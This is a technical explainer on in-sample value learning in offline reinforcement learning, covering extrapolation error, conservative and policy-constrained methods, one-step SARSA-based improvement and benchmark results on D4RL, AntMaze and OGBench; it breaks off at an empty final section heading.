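# In-sample value learning in offline reinforcement learning: how it avoids unseen actions and what it guarantees

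## What goes wrong when a value function is asked about actions the data never show?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making policy from a fixed log of past decisions, without new interaction with the environment. The log might hold a robot's motor commands, or a hospital's treatments and their outcomes. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) lists robotics, education, healthcare and autonomous driving as fields where learning by trial and error can be too expensive or too dangerous. A good method should pick out the better decisions in the log rather than copy all of them, and ideally combine pieces of different recorded runs into a run better than any of them, which researchers call stitching.

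In-sample value learning is one way to do this. It trains a value function, which estimates how much future reward each action leads to, and computes every training target from actions recorded in the log. The goal is still to do better than the recorded behaviour, but using only recorded actions avoids a specific failure of ordinary value learning, which is easiest to see in the equations.

### Values, targets and the fixed log

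The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$. The probability of each next state depends only on $s$ and $a$. For a walking robot, the state could be its joint angles and velocities, the action its motor torques, and the reward its forward speed. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent aims for a high return, the discounted sum of rewards $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

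$V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards when the agent follows policy $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage of $a$ in $s$ is the difference, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$.

The Bellman equation ties neighbouring values together: the value of an action equals its reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. For the best possible policy it reads

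$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'} \Big( \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \Big).$$

Temporal-difference learning turns this equation into a training procedure. Take one recorded transition, compute the right-hand side with the current estimate of $Q$, call the result the target, and nudge $Q(s,a)$ towards it. Using the estimate inside its own target is known as bootstrapping. When $Q$ is a neural network, every update also shifts the targets, so practitioners compute them with a slowly changing copy of the network, the target network, with parameters $\hat\theta$. The Q-learning loss over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is then

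$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\hat\theta}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a) \Big)^2.$$

When actions are continuous, such as torques, an algorithm can't find the maximum of $Q$ by checking every action. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the actor, to output an action with a high $Q$ value. In these methods, $Q$ is called the critic.

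In the offline setting, the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is fixed. One or more behaviour policies chose its actions, and the learner usually does not know which policies they were. Q-learning appears well suited to this setting because its loss does not depend on how $a$ was chosen.

### The maximum over next actions

The trouble sits in one symbol. In the loss, $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$ all come from the log, and $a'$ does not. The maximum ranges over every action available at $s'$, including actions that nobody ever took there. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mark out the scope of the problem: training never evaluates the Q-function at unseen *states*, only at unseen *actions*. (Unseen states become a problem later, when the finished policy acts and drifts away from the recorded situations.)

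Suppose a logged transition with zero reward leads to a state where the log contains two actions, "left" and "right". Left is worth 1 and right is worth 2, and the network has learned both correctly. A third action, "jump", never appears in the log at this state. Its true value is 0, but the network assigns it 5, because its output there is a by-product of fitting other data. The maximum over actions is therefore 5, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the target becomes $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ instead of $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. One zero-reward step earlier, the target becomes 4.05 instead of 1.62, and the error continues back along the logged paths that lead to this state. A policy that chooses the actions with the highest estimated values will head for this state, jump, and collect 0.

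This is worse than an ordinary prediction error because the maximum picks out whichever action the network overrates most. An average over the unlogged actions would mostly cancel the errors if they went up as often as down. Raising the value of the earlier action to 4.5 also changes weights that the whole network shares, which may raise the output for jump and therefore the next target. This feedback loop can make the estimates climb without limit.

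An online agent usually corrects the same mistake quickly. It reaches the state, tries jump, and receives 0, and training on that transition lowers its estimate from 5. An offline agent can't try jump during training, and the log contains no transition to correct the estimate. More gradient steps on the same log add no evidence.

### The experiment that named extrapolation error

The name comes from Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They took DDPG, then a leading actor-critic algorithm for continuous control, and trained it without any interaction on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used three logs, each of which came from another DDPG agent:

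- *Final buffer*: everything an agent experienced over a million training steps, with a lot of random noise on its actions to make the data diverse.
- *Concurrent*: the growing log of an agent in the middle of training. The offline agent learned alongside it, from exactly the same transitions.
- *Imitation*: a million transitions from a trained expert.

In all three cases the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. On the expert data, the offline agent quickly learned to take non-expert actions whose values it had overestimated by extrapolation.

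The concurrent result is striking because both agents ran the same algorithm on the same data, yet there was a large gap between them in every trial. They differed in that only one of them chose the actions that were recorded. When that agent overestimated an action's value, it tried the action, and the new data corrected the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that such optimism can even be a useful form of exploration. The offline agent overestimated other actions, and those estimates went uncorrected because no one tried the actions.

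They listed several causes. One is absent data, as in the example above. Another is that in a random environment a handful of logged outcomes can misrepresent the true odds, and another is that the loss weights each pair by its frequency in the log and not by how often the new policy would meet it. In-sample targets go after the absent actions. They do nothing about a lucky outcome that the log happened to record. (*Bootstrapping error* is a parallel name for the damage from unseen actions, which *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* introduced.)

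The failure was not peculiar to DDPG. Kumar and colleagues tabulate scores for soft actor-critic (SAC), a stronger successor, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. On expert Hopper data, SAC scored 0.7, while behavioural cloning, which imitates the logged actions, scored 109.0. On logs from random policies, though, SAC beat cloning on all three robots, with 30.5 against 2.1 on the running robot HalfCheetah. Imitating a random policy is a very low bar, but the pattern is consistent with extrapolation error being the cause, since random data cover the actions widely and the value function has to extrapolate to fewer of them. Fujimoto and colleagues also found that plain DDPG learned successfully from just 5,000 random steps on two toy tasks. Extrapolation error therefore depends on how much of the action space the log covers, not just on working offline.

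### Two older remedies, and the in-sample idea

One remedy constrains the policy. In batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), from the same 2018 work, a generative model learns to imitate the log and proposes several candidate actions at $s'$. A small network shifts each candidate by at most $\Phi$, and the target uses the candidate that the critic values most. In the example the model would rarely propose jump, so the 5 would rarely reach a target. With one candidate and no shift, BCQ resembles imitation; with many candidates and a large $\Phi$, it approaches ordinary Q-learning, and on expert data widening $\Phi$ did make performance drop and the values less stable. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, got rid of the generative model. Their method, TD3+BC, takes the online algorithm TD3, normalises the states, and adds a single imitation term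 to the actor's objective:

$$\pi = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big( \lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2 \Big).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how far high values may pull the actor from the logged action $a$. The critic's targets still use actions the actor proposes, and only the closeness penalty keeps those actions near the data. *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that this kind of penalty produces poor policies when the data come from a suboptimal policy.

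The other remedy leaves the policy unconstrained and lowers the values of unseen actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar and colleagues, adds a penalty to the usual squared temporal-difference error:

$$\alpha \Big( \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\, a\sim\mu}\, Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\, Q(s,a) \Big).$$

Here $\mu$ is a distribution that favours actions with high values under the current critic. Minimising the penalty lowers those values and raises the values of logged actions, so the 5 for jump falls while the values of left and right rise somewhat. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a large enough weight $\alpha$, the policy's expected value under the learned critic is a lower bound on its true value. The bound holds on average over the policy's actions, so the value of a single logged action may still be too high. The penalty is also larger for actions that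 are rarer in the log, even if they are good.

Both remedies let training evaluate the critic at unlogged actions and then try to make the answer harmless. In-sample learning doesn't evaluate it there in the first place. For a small problem with a finite table of values, Fujimoto and colleagues had already written such a rule down:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a':\,(s',a') \in \mathcal{D}} Q(s',a').$$

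In the example, this gives 1.8 whatever the network outputs for jump. More generally, any target that takes a weighted average over left and right lies between 0.9 and 1.8. One-step methods use the value of the behaviour that produced the log, which lies inside that interval. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL), which is designed to approach the upper end.

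Even with no bad values in the targets, the critic can still be wrong about jump. Fujimoto and colleagues give a small example. There are two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and the agent can choose $a_0$ or $a_1$ in either. The only reward is 1, for taking $a_1$ at $s_0$. The log holds the optimal loop, which takes $a_1$ at $s_0$, then $a_0$ at $s_1$, and returns to $s_0$. An older kernel-based method, which values an action by its logged examples in similar states, learns the correct values for the two logged pairs (5.26 for $a_1$ and 4.74 for $a_0$ at $\gamma = 0.9$). But the log has only one example of each action, so the method gives each action the same value in both states. The targets are correct, but choosing the action with the higher value makes the agent take $a_1$ in both states, which is wrong at $s_1$.

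### In-sample is narrower than in-support

*In-sample* and *in-support* actions are easy to confuse. An action is in-sample at a state if the log records it there. It is in-support if the behaviour policy had a positive probability of taking it there, whether or not it did.

Suppose the behaviour policy jumps 1% of the time, and the log contains 50 visits to the state. The chance that no jump appears in the log is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. In that case jump is in-support but not in-sample, and the critic has no data on it. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both use a stricter notion of support, which requires an action's probability to exceed a small threshold $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, jump would be outside the support too.

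The literature uses these terms somewhat inconsistently. Xiao and colleagues use "in-sample max" for a maximum over all actions with positive probability, which is in-support in the terms above. Kostrikov and colleagues also write their ideal target as a maximum over the support, but they estimate it by evaluating the critic only at logged pairs.

To stay in-support, a method needs some estimate of what the behaviour policy would do, and if that estimate comes from a fitted model, it can be wrong. An in-sample target needs no such model. Xiao and colleagues object that BCQ draws its candidate actions from an estimate of the behaviour policy, so some of them may be out-of-sample anyway. With slightly different settings, BCQ's values on HalfCheetah sometimes became unstable after 750,000 or more iterations, and Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that the generative model had begun to output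 actions unlike the data.

In-sample learning has trouble with continuous states, though. A robot with continuous joint angles almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so the log typically holds one action per state, and taking the maximum over one action gives no improvement. An in-sample critic can therefore learn about better choices only by generalising across similar states. Kostrikov and colleagues state that their method relies on this generalisation.

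### D4RL, AntMaze and OGBench

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from two families of simulated tasks. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) built D4RL because researchers had mostly been testing on logs from the training runs of online algorithms, which look little like real-world data. D4RL keeps some of these logs for continuity. Its locomotion tasks use Hopper, HalfCheetah and a two-legged walker, with data from random, half-trained and expert policies and from mixtures of them. The robots in the data are already attempting the task used to test the learned policy, so a method can do fairly well by imitating the better parts of the log.

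AntMaze is harder. A four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal, and receives a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 at every other step. In most of the datasets, a planner sent the robot between places other than the test goal, so the log may contain a walk from A to B and another from B to C when the task is to get from A to C. Value learning has to carry a single distant reward back over hundreds of steps, and imitation has few examples of the full route to copy. In Kumar and colleagues' table, cloning, SAC and three policy-constraint methods all scored 0 on the medium and large mazes, apart from a single 8.0. CQL scored 61.2 and 53.7 on the medium mazes and about 15 on the large ones.

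Researchers disagree about whether AntMaze tests stitching. Fu and colleagues designed it to do so, but Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *OGBench*, argue that the original D4RL mazes do not challenge stitching. They also distinguish regular stitching, which improves on suboptimal runs by recombining them, from *goal stitching*, which joins the start of one run to the end of another to reach a goal that no single run connects to that start. Goal stitching matters even when every recorded run is perfect. A high AntMaze score is therefore good evidence that a method can propagate a sparse reward a long way, but weaker evidence that it joined separate trajectories.

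OGBench tests the joining of trajectories more directly. It has 85 datasets across eight types of environment. Its "navigate" data contain long walks through a maze, while its "stitch" data contain only walks of at most four maze cells, so reaching a goal may require joining up to eight of them. An "explore" set contains noisy random wandering. In the medium ant maze, a goal-conditioned version of IQL, which takes the goal as an extra input, reached 71% of its goals when trained on navigate data and 29% when trained on stitch data. OGBench's tasks are also longer, at up to about 3,000 steps for a simulated humanoid, compared with about 400 in D4RL's AntMaze.

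Park and colleagues built OGBench to test policies that can pursue any goal. They also supply 410 single-task variants, each with one fixed goal and rewards rewritten to match, which makes it an ordinary offline problem. Researchers now commonly report results on a standard subset of ten environments with five tasks each, half locomotion and half manipulation, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) does.

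D4RL remains the default benchmark, but it depends on simulation software that nobody maintains any more. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) regenerated the D4RL datasets on current software, and the AntMaze ranking changed. Cloning now averages 47.0 over the six mazes, IQL 48.6, TD3+BC 55.5 and CQL 31.9. CQL beat cloning on all six mazes in the 2020 table but loses on five of them here. AWAC, an actor-critic method whose actor imitates logged actions with more weight on those of higher advantage, has the best average, 72.8. The exact order is uncertain because these scores average only three seeds and use the best checkpoint of each run, which favors unstable methods. But AntMaze scores from the original and regenerated data are clearly not comparable.

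## How far does it get to learn only the value of the logged behaviour?

The simplest in-sample target has no maximum in it. Most logs record whole runs, so for each transition the learner also knows $a'$, the action that the behaviour policy went on to take at $s'$. Putting that action into the target gives

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s',a')\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big( r + \gamma\, Q_{\hat\theta}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a) \Big)^2.$$

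The five items $s, a, r, s', a'$ spell SARSA, the name of an online algorithm from the 1990s. The loss differs from the Q-learning loss only in using the value of the logged next action $a'$ instead of the maximum value over actions.

### Whose values these are

Hold the target network fixed for a moment. A mean minimises a squared error, so the best prediction for a pair $(s,a)$ is the mean of all the targets that follow this pair in the log. The behaviour policy, written $\beta$, chose every $a'$, so with plenty of data that mean is an average over $\beta$'s own choices. Training settles when the prediction and the target agree:

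$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\beta(\cdot|s')}\, Q(s',a').$$

This is the Bellman equation for $\beta$, and $Q^\beta$ is its only solution. In a finite table, repeated updates converge to it. If every entry of the current estimate is wrong by at most $\delta$, the next target is wrong by at most $\gamma\delta$, because averaging can't enlarge the error and discounting multiplies it by $\gamma$.

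In the earlier example, left is worth 1 and right is worth 2. If the log goes left nine times out of ten, the average value there is 1.1, and the target for the step before, which has zero reward, is $0.9 \times 1.1 = 0.99$. This target doesn't use the network's inflated value for jump, but it is well below the 1.8 that an agent could get by always going right.

When several policies produced the log, $\beta$ is their mixture, and $Q^\beta$ gives the value of an agent that picks one of those policies anew at every step, though such an agent may never have acted. The learner could also skip bootstrapping and fit $Q$ to a Monte Carlo estimate, the discounted sum of rewards that followed each state-action pair in the log. This removes the network's errors from the target but makes the target noisier.

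Shi, Dadashi and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Q-Function Regularization*, tested the SARSA loss with neural networks on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets. On logged pairs, the distribution of learned values largely overlapped with that of the returns that followed. They also fed the critic uniformly random actions, which seldom received much higher values than the best logged ones. Both checks compare histograms, so they could miss errors on individual pairs that cancel out. Still, the second check would have exposed a critic that assigned 5 to jump in many states.

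### What a single improvement step can do

A one-step method learns $Q^\beta$, picks better actions against it, and stops there. It never learns the values of the new policy. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, justify this with the performance difference lemma, a result from 2002. If $J$ is a policy's expected return, then for any policy $\pi$

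$$J(\pi) - J(\beta) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi} Q^\beta(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta} Q^\beta(s,a) \Big),$$

where $d^\pi$ is the discounted share of time that $\pi$ spends in each state. If $\pi$ prefers actions with above-average $Q^\beta$ in every state, every term on the right is positive or zero, and the new policy is at least as good as the old one.

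"One step" refers to one round of improvement. The new policy makes the better choice at every state it reaches, so it can follow one recorded run for a while and then switch to another. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) makes this point about HOFLON, an industrial control method whose Monte Carlo critic estimates the value of past operating practice. By repeating the choice at successive states, HOFLON can combine actions from different runs and may achieve a higher return than any in the data.

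The lemma assumes an exact $Q^\beta$, and $d^\pi$ covers the states that the new policy visits, where the log may have little data. A companion bound uses the logged states instead, but includes a penalty on the distance between $\pi$ and $\beta$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the theoretical multiplier on that penalty is about 200 times the largest expected advantage, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues replace it with a tuned coefficient. The bound supports staying near the data but doesn't guarantee the scores they report.

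A single step can also miss the optimum when every value is exact. Suppose that one state earlier the agent can either "stop" for a reward of 1.2 or "go" on to the state with left and right, both of which end the run. Since the logged behaviour mostly goes left, "go" has a $Q^\beta$ of 0.99, so the one-step policy stops and collects 1.2. The best policy goes on and then turns right, for 1.8. The one-step policy would also turn right in that state, but the $Q^\beta$ of "go" is the expected return when the logged behaviour chooses there. A second round, using the values of the *improved* policy, would fix this because "go" would then be worth 1.8.

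Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, proved that a single step of policy improvement is enough in one fairly broad class of problems. Transitions must be deterministic, runs finite and returns undiscounted, and the only reward must come at the end and be either low or high. The behaviour policy must also have a nonzero chance of reaching the high reward from every state where that is possible. Then any action whose $Q^\beta$ exceeds the low reward leads to a state from which the high reward is still reachable, so always choosing the action with the highest $Q^\beta$ leads to the high reward. The stop-or-go example falls outside this class because it has three different final rewards.

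Reaching a goal within a time limit fits this description quite well. But the proof needs exact values, and when the behaviour policy seldom reaches the goal, a network has to learn tiny differences in value between actions. Kostrikov and colleagues found one-step scores near zero on the larger AntMaze mazes. Outside the class, the loss may be small. In a gridworld that Gulcehre and colleagues built, a random policy had a value of −9.518 at the start state, one improvement step raised it to 42.160, and the optimum was 42.359.

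### The 2021 comparison

Brandfonbrener and colleagues asked whether further rounds of policy evaluation and improvement help when a network has to estimate everything from a fixed log. They wrote one template for the whole family of methods. It starts from $\hat\beta$, an imitation of the behaviour policy. Each of its $K$ rounds estimates the current policy's $Q$ from the log, then improves the policy against that estimate without moving too far from $\hat\beta$.

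- *One-step*: $K=1$. The critic learns only $Q^\beta$, from logged next actions.
- *Multi-step*: they used $K=5$ and trained the critic for another 200,000 gradient steps after each policy update, with next actions drawn from the new policy.
- *Iterative*: the usual actor-critic pattern, which alternates small updates to the actor and the critic thousands of times.

Only the first has in-sample targets. They tried three operators for the improvement step. One samples $M$ actions from $\hat\beta$ and takes the one the critic values most. They call it Easy BCQ because it is BCQ without the network that shifts the candidates. Another maximises $Q$ minus $\alpha$ times the reverse KL divergence from $\hat\beta$, a measure that grows quickly when the policy puts weight on actions that $\hat\beta$ rarely takes. The last is exponentially weighted imitation, which copies logged actions with weight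 $\exp(\tau(\hat Q - \hat V))$. Easy BCQ and the reverse KL operator evaluate the critic at unlogged actions, so a one-step method can have a fully in-sample critic and still extrapolate when it extracts the policy.

One-step methods usually beat the best iterative scores in Fu and colleagues' D4RL paper, but that comparison mixes different codebases and different operators. A better test kept the reverse KL operator and the code the same, and changed only how often the critic re-evaluated the policy. These are the results, as means with standard errors:

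| Dataset | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 55.6 ± 0.2 | 40.8 ± 8.6 | 47.4 ± 3.5 |
| walker2d-medium | 85.6 ± 0.4 | 75.9 ± 0.5 | 75.4 ± 0.8 |
| hopper-medium | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 53.0 ± 1.0 | 54.2 ± 0.6 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 93.5 ± 0.1 | 93.6 ± 0.3 | 93.6 ± 0.2 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 110.9 ± 0.1 | 76.3 ± 15.9 | 108.2 ± 0.3 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 102.1 ± 1.3 | 101.3 ± 3.9 | 82.7 ± 7.4 |
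| halfcheetah-random | 6.9 ± 1.0 | 13.7 ± 1.7 | 16.3 ± 1.6 |
| walker2d-random | 6.1 ± 0.3 | 5.0 ± 0.3 | 5.1 ± 0.3 |
| hopper-random | 7.8 ± 0.3 | 15.4 ± 2.9 | 9.7 ± 0.1 |

On medium data, which comes from partly trained policies, the one-step method scored higher on all three robots, by almost 30 points on Hopper. On medium-expert data it tied or scored higher. On random data it scored lower on HalfCheetah and Hopper, though every score there is very low.

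Each figure averages ten training seeds, with 100 test episodes per seed. For each method and dataset, Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried six values of $\alpha$ in the simulator with three seeds, picked the best, and added seven more seeds. The tuning therefore used interaction that a strictly offline learner wouldn't have, and the final average includes the three tuning seeds. They tuned all three versions the same way, so this shouldn't favour one-step much. If anything, tuning helped the other two more, because their scores collapsed quickly under a badly chosen $\alpha$, often after a promising start, while one-step scores changed little.

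With a very large $\alpha$ the three versions performed about the same. A policy that has hardly moved from $\beta$ has nearly the same values as $\beta$, so re-evaluating it adds little. (Under some assumptions, a CQL-style penalty of one particular strength also leads to the one-step policy.)

### Why re-evaluation went wrong

Brandfonbrener and colleagues distinguish two causes, one of which is distribution shift. The log is most informative about policies that act like $\beta$. As $\pi$ moves away from $\beta$, fewer recorded transitions resemble anything $\pi$ would do, and the estimate of $Q^\pi$ gets noisier. To isolate this effect, they saved 90 policies from iterative runs on halfcheetah-medium, trained a critic for each from scratch on a separate dataset of 1,000 runs, and compared its predictions with actual returns in the simulator. The squared error rose with the policy's divergence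 from $\beta$, and generally over the course of training, so fresh data of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

The other cause, which they call iterative error exploitation, comes from using the *same* data in every round. Let $\varepsilon(s,a)$ be the critic's error in the Bellman equation at each pair. Suppose for simplicity that it depends on the log and not on the policy under evaluation. Then the learned values satisfy

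$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \varepsilon(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi}\, \hat Q^\pi(s',a').$$

This is an ordinary Bellman equation with reward $r + \varepsilon$. The error acts as a false reward, and the estimate splits into two parts:

$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \varepsilon(s_t,a_t).$$

The second part is the value that $\pi$ would have if the errors were its only reward. Every improvement step raises the sum of the two parts, so the policy learns to collect errors along with real rewards. Suppose a state carries a false bonus of 0.5, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the behaviour policy is in that state one step in fifty, the bonus adds about 0.1 to its estimated value. For a policy that stays there, the bonus adds 5. The errors also tend to be larger where data are scarce, so a policy that learns to collect them moves further from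 the logged data, where the errors are larger still. A one-step method improves the policy only once, using values that count the false rewards only as often as the behaviour policy would meet them.

The argument assumes that $\varepsilon$ is the same for all policies, but it is enough for the errors to be highly correlated from round to round. Most implementations start each critic from the previous one, which helps to correlate the errors.

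The effect appears in a 15 × 15 gridworld without any neural network. The top right corner gives a reward of 1, and cells along the left and bottom walls give random rewards with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. The behaviour policy acts optimally 20% of the time and randomly otherwise, and the log contains 100 runs of 100 steps. The learner is given the transition dynamics and has to estimate only the rewards. Some wall cells have high estimated rewards by chance, and later rounds of improvement move the policy towards them. In the run that Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate, the policy after the first round was the best.

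The misleading rewards here belong to logged actions, so the in-sample maximum from the previous section would use them too. Any method that improves repeatedly against one dataset therefore risks exploiting errors, even if it never evaluates an unlogged action. Averaging over the logged behaviour adds protection beyond that of staying in-sample.

A control experiment on halfcheetah-medium tested for the same bias on a robot. For policies taken from the iterative algorithm, it compared the critic each policy had trained against with a critic trained from scratch on independent data. The original critics overestimated the true returns. The independently trained critics did not have this bias, although their squared error also grew as the policies moved away from $\beta$. This is good evidence for two separate mechanisms, but the measurements come from one dataset and three seeds.

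### When several steps win

More rounds spread both errors and real rewards further. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this by changing only the behaviour policy in their gridworld. The new policy heads down and to the left, away from the reward, 20% of the time and acts randomly otherwise. With this data, several steps do far better than one. The log contains many more visits to the noisy walls, so the estimates there are accurate and leave few errors to exploit. And because this behaviour seldom reaches the good corner, $Q^\beta$ in distant cells barely reflects the reward there.

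Random robot data cover the actions broadly, and the logged behaviour is a poor guide to the return a good policy could get. The iterative version scored 16.3 on halfcheetah-random, against 6.9 for the one-step version, and the best iterative algorithm in Fu and colleagues' paper reached 35.4.

One experiment looked for the point where the advantage switches, using seven datasets of equal size with between 0% and 100% of the runs from the medium policy and the rest from the random one. The one-step algorithm overtook the iterative one with surprisingly few medium runs. This result is useful because logs with some competent behaviour are probably more common in practice than purely random ones. But it again comes from HalfCheetah with three seeds, and the paper offers no theory of where the switch should happen elsewhere.

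### Discrete actions

When the set of actions is small, as in a video game, the agent can improve the policy without an actor by computing $Q$ for every action and taking the action with the highest value. Gulcehre and colleagues call this behaviour value estimation (BVE). It trains with the SARSA loss and takes its single greedy policy improvement step only when the agent is deployed.

On nine Atari games, BVE had a similar median score to double DQN, a Q-learning method that counteracts overestimation, when both used the full dataset. With smaller subsets, BVE scored clearly higher, and double DQN severely overestimated values. This fits the account above, since less data means larger errors to exploit. Replacing the SARSA target with Monte Carlo returns worked poorly.

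Even when the training targets use only logged actions, the deployed agent can still greedily pick an overrated action such as jump. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore added a ranking penalty, which applies whenever the logged action's value does not exceed another action's value by at least a margin $\nu$. The penalty gives more weight to logged actions from successful runs. In their Atari ablation, it brought the largest improvement, more than avoiding bad targets by switching from Q-learning to SARSA, and combining the two worked best.

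The pattern differed in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. On all four tasks, each with 300 million transitions, BVE beat imitation, CQL and an offline version of the agent that had collected the data, even without the ranking penalty. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that partial observation keeps coverage low no matter how large the log is.

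### The SARSA critic as a regulariser

Shi and colleagues doubted that the SARSA critic was responsible for the one-step results. They compared the one-step method with critic regularized regression (CRR), which has the same exponentially weighted imitation actor but trains its critic on next actions from the current policy. Over the 15 datasets, one-step scored 782.4 in total and CRR scored 758.5. They concluded that the actor's objective probably explains the success.

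That conclusion is too strong for these results. Plain cloning totalled 745.3 in the same table, so neither critic had much influence on the policy. The one-step scores are also far below those Brandfonbrener and colleagues reported in 2021 for the same operator, with 43.2 against 94.1 on Hopper's medium-replay data and 47.9 against 91.7 on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data. They had tuned the strength of the weighting separately for each dataset, which may explain the gap. When the weights are nearly equal, the actor copies all the logged actions about equally and the critic has little effect.

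Shi and colleagues then trained a SARSA critic to estimate $Q^\beta$, froze it, and used it inside TD3+BC. Two small penalties pull the TD3+BC critic towards the frozen one, one at logged pairs and the other at the actor's proposed next actions, where extrapolation error would enter the targets. The frozen critic also sets how strongly the actor should imitate each logged action. The resulting method is no longer in-sample, but the behaviour policy's values constrain its targets. The total score rose from 936.2 for TD3+BC to 1013.2, and to 1021.8 for a variant that also uses an estimate of the highest achievable value. Much of the gain came from Hopper's medium-replay data, where the first version scored 92.6 and TD3+BC scored 39.3. On Hopper's medium-expert data, the score fell from 83.6 to 56.9.

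### Newer tests

The 2021 experiments are now dated. Their iterative algorithms had no ensembles or double critics, and their robots learned from D4RL locomotion data, which often contains good behaviour to copy. More recent tests involve harder tasks or different questions.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion transitions for each of four hard OGBench tasks, such as rearranging eight cubes or steering a humanoid through a giant maze. IQL and three other standard methods failed to master them even with all the data. Their method, SHARSA, plans through subgoals. An imitation policy proposes several states that the robot might reach $n$ steps later, a SARSA critic picks the best one, and a second imitation policy selects actions to reach it. The critic treats the chosen subgoal as the action and adds up $n$ real rewards before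 it bootstraps, so errors pass through far fewer updates. SHARSA and a variant with a second SARSA critic for the low-level actions were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks.

Most of that success may come from the subgoals, but one ablation tested the critic alone. Park and colleagues replaced SARSA with IQL at two settings that lean towards the better logged actions, changing nothing else. SARSA was enough to match the best performance. This is a little surprising, because according to the 2021 account, more than one step should help most when datasets are huge and have broad coverage. But these are goal-reaching tasks, roughly the kind for which Gulcehre and colleagues proved that one step can suffice. Park and colleagues had also removed test goals that might need generalisation beyond the data, and their method assumes that short stretches of the log are close to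 optimal.

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) tests the idea in agents that train without any reward and receive a task only afterwards. The established method, forward-backward representation learning (FB), learns many policies together with predictions of where each one leads, so the policies and predictions keep changing in response to each other. The paper's one-step version predicts only where the *logged* behaviour leads. It uses these predictions to compute $Q^\beta$ for any reward function, then improves the policy once. In code, the main change is to take the next action from the dataset instead of from the policy.

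In a three-state toy problem, one-step FB reached its intended solution almost exactly within 40,000 gradient steps, while the original FB still had visible errors after 100,000. The one-step version scored higher on eight of ten groups of control tasks. The gap was large for a four-legged robot (645 against 246) and a running one (378 against 271), but mostly within the noise on the OGBench tasks, where both versions did badly when learning from state variables. Zheng and colleagues suspect that sparse goal rewards make those tasks difficult. The comparison favours a stable target over a moving one, but FB has to learn a family of policies at once, so its instability is weaker evidence about ordinary actor-critic methods with a single task.

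*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) asks a different question, despite its title, because its steps are successive actors, each held close to the previous one. With an IQL critic, the value targets do not depend on the actors, so the policy can be improved several times without being re-evaluated each time. The 2021 multi-step algorithm did both together. Results on nine locomotion datasets were mixed. When the actors followed the critic's gradient, longer chains of actors raised the average score at moderate strengths of improvement. When the first actor was trained by weighted imitation, longer chains helped on Hopper's medium-replay data, but their performance collapsed on Hopper and HalfCheetah expert data at a setting where a single step still did well. So even when the values stay in-sample and never change, repeated improvement can move the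 policy to actions where those values are wrong.

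## How can a critic estimate the best logged action without querying any other?

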